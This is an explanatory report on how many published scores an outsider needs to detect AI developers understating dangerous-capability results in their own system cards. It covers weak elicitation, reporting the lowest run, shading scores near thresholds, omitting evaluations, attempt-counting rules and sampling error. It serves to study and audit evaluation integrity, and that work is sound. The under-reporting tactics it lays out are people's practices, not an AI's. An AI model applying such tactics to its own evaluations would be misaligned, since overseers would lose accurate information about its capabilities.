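# How many results are needed to detect bias in AI developers' own evaluation reports

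## What a test for biased reporting measures, and what statistical power is

When a company releases a new AI model, it often publishes the results of its own tests in an evaluation report, which it may call a system card, model card or safety card. Some of these tests measure whether the model could contribute to serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. The developer designs or selects the tests, decides how hard to try to bring out the model's full abilities, and publishes the scores. A high score can oblige the developer to pay for new safeguards or postpone a launch, so it has a reason to report low scores. An outsider can check for this bias statistically, given enough scores. The number needed depends on the size of the bias and the noise in the scores.

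### Evaluation reports and capability thresholds

A typical recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released that September. It covers chemical and biological risk, automated AI research, cyberattack skills, the handling of harmful requests, and the model's safety as an agent that uses tools over many steps. It reports several evaluations for each area, most of which yield a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

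*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as measuring a model's performance on proxy tasks, as evidence of how close the model is to a level of ability that could enable severe harm. Testers use proxies because ethics or cost can rule out running the real task from start to finish. For example, they might ask a model what went wrong in a virology experiment instead of having it carry out a weapons project.

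A low score can also mean that the testers did not try very hard. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and any extra tuning that testers use to draw out what a model can do. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for evaluation reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe these choices, along with the number of test items, the model version and the statistical uncertainty of each score.

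The scores help developers decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. Anthropic's biological thresholds are similar. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (the CB-1 threshold) but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one (CB-2). It held the second judgment "with some uncertainty".

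Some thresholds are a single number. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes code which spreads through a network and does damage, with the threshold set at success in 10% of attempts. If a developer publishes 8% for a model that would score 12% at full effort, the model appears to be below the threshold when it is above it. Many real thresholds are vaguer, and developers weigh several scores together, so one understated score may not change their conclusion.

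### Why a low score can be worth something

Crossing a threshold is expensive and causes delays. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and at the Critical threshold this requirement also applies during development. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules also call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Even coming close to a threshold can be expensive. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

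On ordinary benchmarks, developers have the opposite incentive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a "highest number is best" habit in the field, and companies use such numbers to sell models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises gains in coding, reasoning and vision. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared Fable 5.2's 69.9% on a coding benchmark with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and treated the lead as good news for a company about to list its shares. The same firm can therefore benefit from high scores on some tests in its report and low scores on others.

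An incentive does not prove that anyone acts on it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers with a commercial interest in launching scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready, and leave less room for finding failures. This argument is about how organizations behave and is not based on measured scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, however, announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with a developer that always understates its models' capabilities. The following month OpenAI said the same of a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and released it widely with the protections it had built for Astra. Crossing a threshold evidently doesn't have to block a release, which somewhat weakens the incentive to understate capabilities.

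The pressure to report a low result is probably strongest when the result is near a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi objected to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's evaluation reports discuss that risk in terms of a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR, an independent evaluation organization, had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, possibly as much as 3, although its estimate concerned a different internal model. With an estimate this close to a doubling, a modest difference in measurement could change the finding.

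Developers' own figures may soon matter more. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The leaders would base these limits partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published values for that measure come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

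### What the test compares

A bias test compares published scores with the scores that honest reporting would have produced, where "honest" means the full-effort testing that the evaluation report claims or implies. Under-reporting means publishing a dangerous-capability score lower than that testing would have produced, whether deliberately or not. A hurried team that skips a useful tool and a team that hides a good run both publish a number that is too low, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

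Suppose an outsider knows the honest value for each of 16 published scores and subtracts it from the published score. A negative difference means the developer reported too low a score. The differences vary even without bias, because a model does slightly better on some runs than on others. Suppose their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 8 percentage points. These numbers are invented for illustration.

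She starts from the null hypothesis that the developer has no bias and the differences average zero in the long run. Even then, sixteen differences will almost never average exactly zero. The standard error measures how far such an average typically strays from zero by chance. If the differences are independent, it equals their standard deviation divided by the square root of how many there are, which here is 8 / √16 = 2 points.

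Under the null hypothesis, the average lands within 1.96 standard errors of zero about 95% of the time, so she sets her cut-off there and declares a bias only if the average is more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points above or below zero. Her false positive rate, the probability of declaring a bias when none exists, is then 5%. This test is two-sided because it can detect a bias in either direction. A one-sided test detects only low reporting and puts the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the cut-off to 1.645 standard errors, or 3.29 points.

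Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size when that bias exists. If the developer really shades its scores by 4 points, the average difference will scatter around −4 with the same standard error of 2. About half of the time it will fall short of the 3.92-point cut-off, and the outsider will find nothing. Here is the power of her test for several true biases (original calculation from the invented inputs):

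| True under-reporting (points) | Power, two-sided 5% test | Power, one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 26% |
| 4 | 52% | 64% |
| 5 | 71% | 80% |
| 5.6 | 80% | 88% |
| 8 | 98% | 99% |

Low power is common in AI safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight sets of safety prompts to detect a difference between a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts and one that misbehaves on 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. That calculation, like Miller's, compares one model with another. There seems to be no published equivalent for comparing a developer's scores with honest ones, so the sample sizes for that comparison require original calculations.

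### The 2.8 rule

The minimum detectable bias is the smallest bias that a test would detect with a stated power, by convention 80%. It follows from two distances. The first runs from zero to the cut-off, 1.96 standard errors. For the second, imagine the averages that would turn up if the bias were real. They form a bell curve around the true bias, and 80% of them must lie beyond the cut-off. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies on one side of a point 0.84 standard errors from the centre, so the true bias has to sit 0.84 standard errors further out than the cut-off. Adding the distances gives

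minimum detectable bias = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error.

Miller derives the same formula for comparing two models. With the example's standard error of 2 points, it gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, as in the table. For a one-sided test, the multiplier is 1.645 + 0.84, or about 2.5, which gives 5 points. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, gives a one-sided example with a standard error of 0.025 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.063.

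The one-sided test fits the suspicion that developers report low, and it needs about a fifth fewer scores than a two-sided test. But the outsider has to commit to it before she sees the data, and it can't detect a developer that reports high.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent scores, so halving the minimum detectable bias takes four times as many scores. In the example, the minimum detectable bias is 5.6 points with 16 scores, 2.8 points with 64, and 1.4 points with 256.

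*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of whether AI helps people do harm should aim for at least 95% power instead of the conventional 80%, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. At 95% power, the multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.6 (1.96 + 1.645), and the number of scores needed rises by roughly two-thirds. The case for 95% power is less clear for bias tests, since a false alarm amounts to publicly accusing a company.

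With few scores, the rule's multiplier is a little too low, because the outsider has to estimate the spread from the same data. Allowing for that raises the two-sided multiplier to about 3.0 with 16 scores and about 3.7 with five.

### What to count

"Four times as many scores" can be misread, because an evaluation report contains several things one could count, and the counts are not interchangeable. If a developer launches one model and publishes ten evaluations of 200 questions each, the report contains 2,000 test items and ten scores, but it covers only one release from one developer.

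More questions make a single score more precise. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models, under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable. Repeated attempts at the same questions also help. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

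None of this removes variation that affects the whole score at once. A model that gets half of 200 questions right has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions. If differences in how testers run the evaluation add another 5 points of spread (an invented figure), the combined spread is √(3.5² + 5²), or 6.1 points. With 800 questions it falls only to 5.3, and no number of questions will bring it below 5.

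Extra scores average out more of this variation if they are independent. Ten scores from one release often share a model, a testing team and a deadline, so they may carry much less information than ten scores from separate releases. For example, a single decision to put less effort into elicitation could lower all ten. Testing whether developers in general under-report requires scores from several developers, because even a hundred precise scores from one company provide little evidence about the others.

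*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators state the smallest effect they could detect and explain how their results depend on one another. Readers could use both to work out what the published scores can show.

### The unknown honest score

In practice, nobody knows a model's true capability, so a real outsider doesn't know the honest value of every score as the one in the example did. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds, since an untried prompt or tool might reveal more capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists more reliable elicitation as an open research problem. The outsider therefore needs a substitute for the honest score, and the obvious one is a score from someone else's test of the same model.

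But testers elicit models differently, and McCaslin and colleagues note that this can make identical models perform very differently on the same task. The format of the test matters as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question and reported 59% for its o3 model, the same as for the earlier o1. SecureBio, the test's designer, later used a harder format in which the model had to pick out every correct choice, and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Subtracting one o3 score from the other would suggest that OpenAI had reported 15 points too high, but the two parties had used different formats. An outsider can't always copy the developer's method, either. Reed and colleagues checked reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and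 none gave full details of elicitation.

Collecting more scores makes a false finding of bias more likely if the independent tester consistently uses better tools than the developer claimed to use. Even when the developer has reported honestly, the average difference between their scores will approach the difference caused by the tools, and each additional score shrinks the standard error around that wrong number.

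## Choosing the form and size of under-reporting to look for

The outsider calculated her power figures by assuming that the developer under-reports by taking the same number of points off every score. A developer could also publish its lowest-scoring run, lower only the scores that matter for a threshold, or leave an evaluation out of its report. A test that easily detects one of these may miss another, so she has to choose a form and size of under-reporting before she can calculate how many scores she needs.

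In the formulas below, h is the honest score and p is the published score, both in percentage points. The formulas give average effects and do not include chance variation.

### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation on every evaluation produces a constant downward shift of δ points:

p = h − δ

The average difference between published and honest scores is then −δ. A team could cause this gap by allowing the model too few steps per task or by using one plain prompt throughout.

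The size of δ depends on what counts as full effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but says there is always another way to improve a model's score, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. A bias test measures the developer only against the effort its report claims or implies, so a technique discovered a year later doesn't count against the developer.

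The shift can't be constant in percentage points, since a model with a true score of 3% can't lose 5 points. A more realistic assumption is a constant shift in the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Lowering the log-odds by 0.2 takes 5 points off a score of 50%, but only about 2 points off a score of 10% or 90% (original calculation). If weak elicitation works like this, scores in the middle of the range are the most useful for detecting it.

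### The lowest of several runs

Suppose a developer runs the same evaluation K times and publishes the lowest result. If σ is the standard deviation from run to run, then on average

p = h − c × σ

where c depends on K. With two runs, c is easy to derive. The gap between two independent runs averages 1.13 standard deviations, and the lower run sits half that gap below their mean, which gives 0.56. The table shows c for bell-shaped, independent runs, and the resulting shift if σ is 2 points (an assumed value).

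| Runs (K) | Shift in standard deviations (c) | Shift if σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

Further runs add less and less bias. The developer would need about 100 runs to lower a score by 5 points this way. Picking the lowest run therefore produces a large bias only when the evaluation is very noisy.

A developer can also under-report without meaning to. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic follows an implicit stopping rule: it tests many snapshots of a model during training, adjusts the training, and releases a snapshot once enough evaluations pass. The complaint was about tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the same arithmetic would apply to capability tests, where passing means scoring low enough. If the snapshots' scores differ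 mainly by luck, the score of the one that passes is too low, but if that snapshot is a weaker model, its low score is accurate.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains a possible example. In one task, the model has to train a four-legged robot to move, and the threshold is a score of 1. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4's highest score was 0.35, but adds that an earlier snapshot scored right at the threshold. Because Anthropic disclosed the higher result, readers can adjust for it themselves.

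### Scores near a threshold, and missing evaluations

A developer that cares only about thresholds would leave most of its scores alone. Let T be the threshold and δ the most it is willing to take off:

p = h − δ if h is at least T but less than T + δ; otherwise p = h

With a threshold of 50% and a δ of 5 points, an honest score of 52% becomes 47%, while scores of 40% and 70% don't change. If a share q of all scores falls inside the window, the average difference is −qδ, which can be tiny. But the practice also leaves too few scores just above the threshold and too many just below it. An outsider can look for this pattern without knowing any honest scores.

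She can define the window only where the developer has stated a numerical threshold. Anthropic's system card gives a threshold of a 50% pass rate for a set of 42 hard software tasks, but says there is no clear threshold for a test of creative biology.

If the developer leaves out evaluations with high scores, every published score can be honest and the overall picture still too low. With f the share of evaluations it leaves out, O their average score, and P the average of those it publishes,

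published average − average of all evaluations = −f × (O − P)

Suppose a developer runs ten evaluations and drops one on which the model scored 70%, while the other nine average 40%. The published average is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points below the average of all ten. An outsider who re-ran the nine published evaluations would find no bias, however many models she checked. To detect the omission, she would need a list of the evaluations the developer ran.

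Reports differ in how much they contain. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, counted ten evaluations of biological risk for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any. But a short report is weak evidence of this form of bias, because the developer may not have run the missing tests or may have withheld details that could help an attacker.

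### Which attempts count

The rule for counting attempts can change a score more than any of the shifts above. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If testers average over attempts, the model scores 10%. If they count the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the model scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 30 attempts, it scores 96%.

That calculation assumes the same 10% chance on every task. If the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, it scores 10% under either rule. Real evaluations fall between these two cases. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 when any of ten attempts counted, a gain of 20 percentage points. If it had had the same chance on every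 puzzle, it would have solved about 97% of them in ten attempts (original calculation). The older GPT-4 went from 40 puzzles to 53, a gain of 15 points.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that OpenAI and Anthropic give a model only one attempt at AI research tasks, although real users often get several attempts or can easily pick the best output. He added that Anthropic had once planned to allow ten. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic's reason for allowing ten tries was that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a later Anthropic report that still used the ten-attempt rule.

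The system card for Claude 4 supports part of the criticism. Anthropic ran Opus 4 ten times on the 42 software tasks but averaged the results. The model passed an average of 16.6 tasks, or 39.5%, which was below the 50% threshold. Anthropic was more generous on other tests, allowing 30 attempts at hacking challenges and reporting the best run on some machine-learning tasks. The original ten-try rule also applied to a different set of five tasks, which Anthropic had called placeholders and expected to change substantially. This makes it hard to say that Anthropic changed the rule for a given test.

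Stein-Perlman's post has no identifiable reply from Anthropic. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals* (2025), he mentioned that a "reasonable Anthropic human" disagreed with him about single attempts, but he didn't give that person's argument. In the system card, Anthropic does defend averaging on the creative biology test, on the grounds that an attacker couldn't know which answer was right. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average on that test and 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers per question counted.

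This argument is weaker for software, where a user can often run the code to see whether it works. A better defence is probably that Anthropic's threshold requires a model to complete most of the tasks "reliably", and an average measures reliability. Using an average could well have decided whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. If ten attempts had helped it as much as they helped the two older models on InterCode-CTF, its score would have risen to between 55% and 60%, above the threshold. This is a rough illustration, since the models and tasks are different.

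A developer that states its counting rule and follows it is not under-reporting in the sense used here. The outsider has to apply the same rule, just as she has to match the format of a test. These rules vary between developers, as a comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, shows. Anthropic counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and OpenAI did so if any of 12 succeeded. OpenAI often allowed only one attempt on tests of AI self-improvement, and took the consensus of 32 answers to multiple-choice biology questions. The institute found no mention of the rule in Google DeepMind's or Meta's reports. According to Stein-Perlman, one Google DeepMind score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

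### How much better elicitation raises scores

To choose a plausible δ, the outsider can look at cases where someone retested a model with a better set-up. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects several from cybersecurity. The table shows two of these, the InterCode-CTF result for GPT-4o, and a comparison that Stein-Perlman made.

| Evaluation | Weaker result | Stronger result | Gain (points) |
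|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow | 5% | 100% | 95 |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 30% | 92% | 62 |
| Subset of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 21% | 51% | 30 |

Meta published the low CyberSecEval 2 results, and Google's Project Zero security team got the high ones in a project called Naptime. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the same model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on its first attempt with the new scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and 100% when given several attempts. The scaffold therefore accounts for 66 points of the 95-point gain, and the extra attempts account for the other 29.

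On InterCode-CTF, ten attempts with the original agent raised GPT-4o's score from 30% to 50%. A better agent, which had more tools and turns and planned and reasoned before acting, raised it to 92% with five attempts. The headline comparison in Turtayev and colleagues' 2024 paper, from 29% to 95%, is less useful here because the low score came from Google's Gemini 1.0 and the high score from an agent that combined two OpenAI models. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) warns of the same problem in newer work on automated hacking, where readers can't tell whether a new agent or a stronger model produced the gain if both changed at once. Turtayev and colleagues also suspected that some of the puzzles had been in the models' training data, though they believed the improvement was real.

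Only the RE-Bench case compares a developer's own score with an outsider's. Anthropic got 21% for Claude Sonnet 3.6, and METR had got 51%. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable because of infrastructure differences. Stein-Perlman assumed the real reason for the gap was Anthropic's weaker elicitation, but acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

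None of these gains is a good estimate of typical under-reporting. Researchers are more likely to write up a re-test that produced a large gain, and most of these cases involve agents that work in many steps, where a missing tool can ruin a run. The gain on InterCode-CTF also took five weeks of work. The effect of extra work on scores is also hard to predict. In a hacking competition that Petrov and Volkov organized in March 2025, one team spent about 500 hours on its agent and another spent 17, and both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

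Smaller lapses are a better guide. Turtayev and colleagues took their best agent, which solved 81 of 85 puzzles, and changed one component at a time:

| Change to the agent | Puzzles solved (of 85) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o makes the plan, instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2.4 |
| Extra software packages removed | 78 | 3.5 |
| Time limit per command cut from 5 minutes to 10 seconds | 78 | 3.5 |
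| 10 turns per puzzle instead of 30 | 77 | 4.7 |
| Older method of reading the model's commands | 73 | 9.4 |

The losses in points are this report's own calculations. A difference of two or three puzzles could easily be chance. The agent had five attempts at each puzzle and scored close to perfect, so the same lapses might lower the score more on a harder test. Still, the table suggests that one ordinary shortcut can lower a score by roughly 2 to 10 points.

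Anthropic's system card contains a similar figure from a developer. On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating, but suggested that prompts tuned mainly for the older model might explain some of the gap. If they explained all of it, the accidental shift would be 8.5 points, or more if Opus 4 was better at these tasks. Both scores were well below the threshold of 0.6.

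### Evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have studied testers with a stake in the results for much longer. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results about 1.27 times as often as studies with other sponsors. Standard assessments of study quality did not explain the difference.

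*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) shows how such a gap arises, using the US drug regulator's file on 74 trials. The regulator had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 remained unpublished, and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. The average effect in the journals was 32% larger than in the regulator's file. Most of the missing trials fit the fourth form of under-reporting, which re-running published tests can't detect.

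The comparison with drug studies makes bias among AI developers more plausible, but it can't supply a value for δ because nobody can convert a ratio of favourable results into points on a hacking test. Sponsored and independent drug studies often test different products at different doses, whereas an outsider can re-run an AI evaluation on the same model. A drug company also nearly always wants its product to look effective, but an AI developer's incentive varies from test to test. Finally, an outsider checking AI developers has no equivalent of the regulator's file.

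### The scenarios to test

A sample-size calculation should cover a range of shifts, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10 points, because the evidence doesn't favor one size. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points, publishing the lower of two runs lowers the reported score by about 1 point, and publishing the lowest of ten lowers it by about 3. The single changes to the InterCode-CTF agent lowered its score by between 2 and 9 points. A shift of 50 points is possible but needs no power calculation, since one careful re-run would reveal it.

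The share of scores a developer lowers matters as much as how far it lowers them. The grid below compares a developer that lowers every score with one that lowers only a fifth of them, perhaps those near a threshold. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and the averages are this report's own calculations.

| Shift in each affected score (points) | Average shift, all scores affected | Average shift, one fifth affected | Added spread, one fifth affected |
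|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

A shift of 5 points in one fifth of the scores lowers the average by only 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. A test based on the average difference can barely distinguish this from a 1-point shift in every score. The last column gives the standard deviation that mixing shifted and honest scores adds to the differences. Even a 10-point shift in one fifth of the scores raises the total standard deviation only from the earlier example's 8 points to 8.9.

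The number of scores needed quadruples when the bias halves, so it grows about 25-fold when the average shift falls to a fifth. The outsider can reduce this to about five-fold if she knows in advance which fifth of the scores to suspect, because she can then test those alone, at their full 5-point shift. She has to choose that fifth before seeing the results, because if she picks the lowest-looking fifth afterwards, she will find an apparent bias even in an honest developer's scores.

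## Measuring the noise in reported scores

The 8-point spread in the earlier examples was invented. To replace it, the outsider has to find out how much a developer's score and an independent score for the same model differ when both parties are honest. The developer's score minus the independent one is the paired difference. It varies partly because of sampling error, which is luck in which questions a test contains and how the model happens to answer them, and partly because of set-up variation, which comes from the two parties running the test differently. Formulas give a good estimate of sampling error, but only experiments can measure set-up variation, and few researchers have run them on dangerous-capability tests.

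### Sampling error in one score

Suppose a test has n questions, each marked right or wrong, and the model gets a share p of them right. The binomial standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the testers could have used. The table applies it to three cases (original calculations). The 198 questions match the size of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, and the 40 tasks match the size of Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

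| Test and score | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 198 questions, 85% correct | 2.5 | 80% to 90% |
| 40 tasks, 50% solved | 7.9 | 35% to 65% |
| 10 tasks, 50% solved | 15.8 | 19% to 81% |

If two honest testers each drew a different set of ten tasks from the same pool, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of √2 × 15.8, or about 22 points. A 5-point bias would be undetectable in a single comparison.

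The binomial formula works only when each answer is marked right or wrong. For tests that give partial credit, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the observed spread of the question scores, because the binomial formula tends to overstate it.

It also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. A biology test might ask five questions about the same failed experiment, and a model that misunderstands the experiment will tend to miss all five. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The analyst takes every pair of questions in the same group, multiplies their two deviations from the average score, and adds the products to the ordinary variance:

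clustered variance = ordinary variance + (2 / n²) × sum of the products

When the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers in each group are all right or all wrong, each group counts as one question.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same 250 maths problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on a third test. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the DROP questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones (original calculation: 9,622 / 3.05²).

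Dangerous-capability tests have far fewer questions, so correlation between questions adds more to their standard errors. If 40 tasks came in eight groups of five, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error at a score of 50% would rise from 7.9 to 13.7 percentage points.

### Repeated answers and shared questions

Asking each question several times reduces the luck in answering but doesn't change which questions the test contains. Miller separates the two. Let V be the variance in difficulty between questions, A the average variance from luck in answering a given question, and K the number of answers per question. Then

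variance of the score = (V + A / K) / n

If the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, V is 1/12 and A is 1/6. Luck in answering then accounts for two-thirds of the variance when the model answers each question once. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeated asking can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

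A bias test can also remove that remainder if both parties use the same questions. If the set happens to contain easy questions, both scores rise by the same amount, and the outsider removes the effect by subtracting one from the other. Miller recommends this paired comparison for two different models, where the error cancels only partly because different questions are hard for each model. By his formula, if the two models' question scores are equally spread out and their answers involve no randomness, a correlation of 0.5 between those scores halves the variance of the difference. In a bias test, both parties test the same model. If they also run the test in the same way, each question is equally hard in both runs, and the error from choosing questions cancels completely.

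The table shows the effect for 198 questions under Miller's assumption about difficulty, with both parties collecting the same number of answers (original calculations).

| Answers per question | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference, separate questions | Standard error of the difference, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
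| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The outsider can get the cancellation by subtracting one total from the other, without the developer's question-by-question results. She needs question-level data only to estimate the remaining noise, and she can get that from her own repeated runs. The questions also don't have to represent virology or hacking in general, because she is checking only whether the developer reported this particular test correctly.

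Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score changes between identical runs. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for an agent to fix, with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For a score of 35% on 500 tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is larger because it includes variation from the choice of tasks, and the tasks didn't change between these runs.

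If both parties run such a test once, run-to-run variation alone gives the paired difference a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gap between two agents with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each, and a 1-point gap takes 36. Their median standard deviation of 1.5 points is a little below the 2 points assumed earlier for a developer that publishes its lowest run. With the smaller figure, picking the lowest of ten runs would lower the score by 2.3 points instead of 3.1. On a 40-task test with similar tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation would be 1.5 × √(500/40), or 5.3 points, so picking the lowest run would lower the score much more.

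Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, does not remove the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation at zero as at the recommended settings, because rounding and other computing quirks still change the model's output slightly. In one of their examples, two runs at temperature zero began with 93 identical tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one run searched for a particular piece of code, which led to a fix in the wrong place, while the other looked through the source more broadly and solved the task.

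A lower temperature can also change the average score. The model DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature on theoretical grounds, and gave an example in which lowering it to zero raises a model's expected score on a true-or-false test from 67% to 75%.

### When the model never succeeds

A model sometimes fails every task in a dangerous-capability test. The binomial formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model could never succeed. A more useful calculation asks how high the true success rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

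95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 7.2% for 0 successes in 40 attempts, 26% for 0 in 10, and 1.5% for 0 in 198. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates it well except for very small tests. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluation results, includes a two-sided version called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end for 0 in 40 is higher, at 8.8%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

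In the earlier example, the threshold was success in 10% of attempts. A result of 0 in 40 supports the claim that the model is below it, but one success in 40 would raise the upper bound to 11.3% and undermine the claim. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 consecutive failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the same number for harmful responses to safety prompts.

These bounds assume independent attempts. Forty attempts at the same four tasks give a good estimate of the model's performance on those tasks, but little information about its performance on others it might find easier.

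*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

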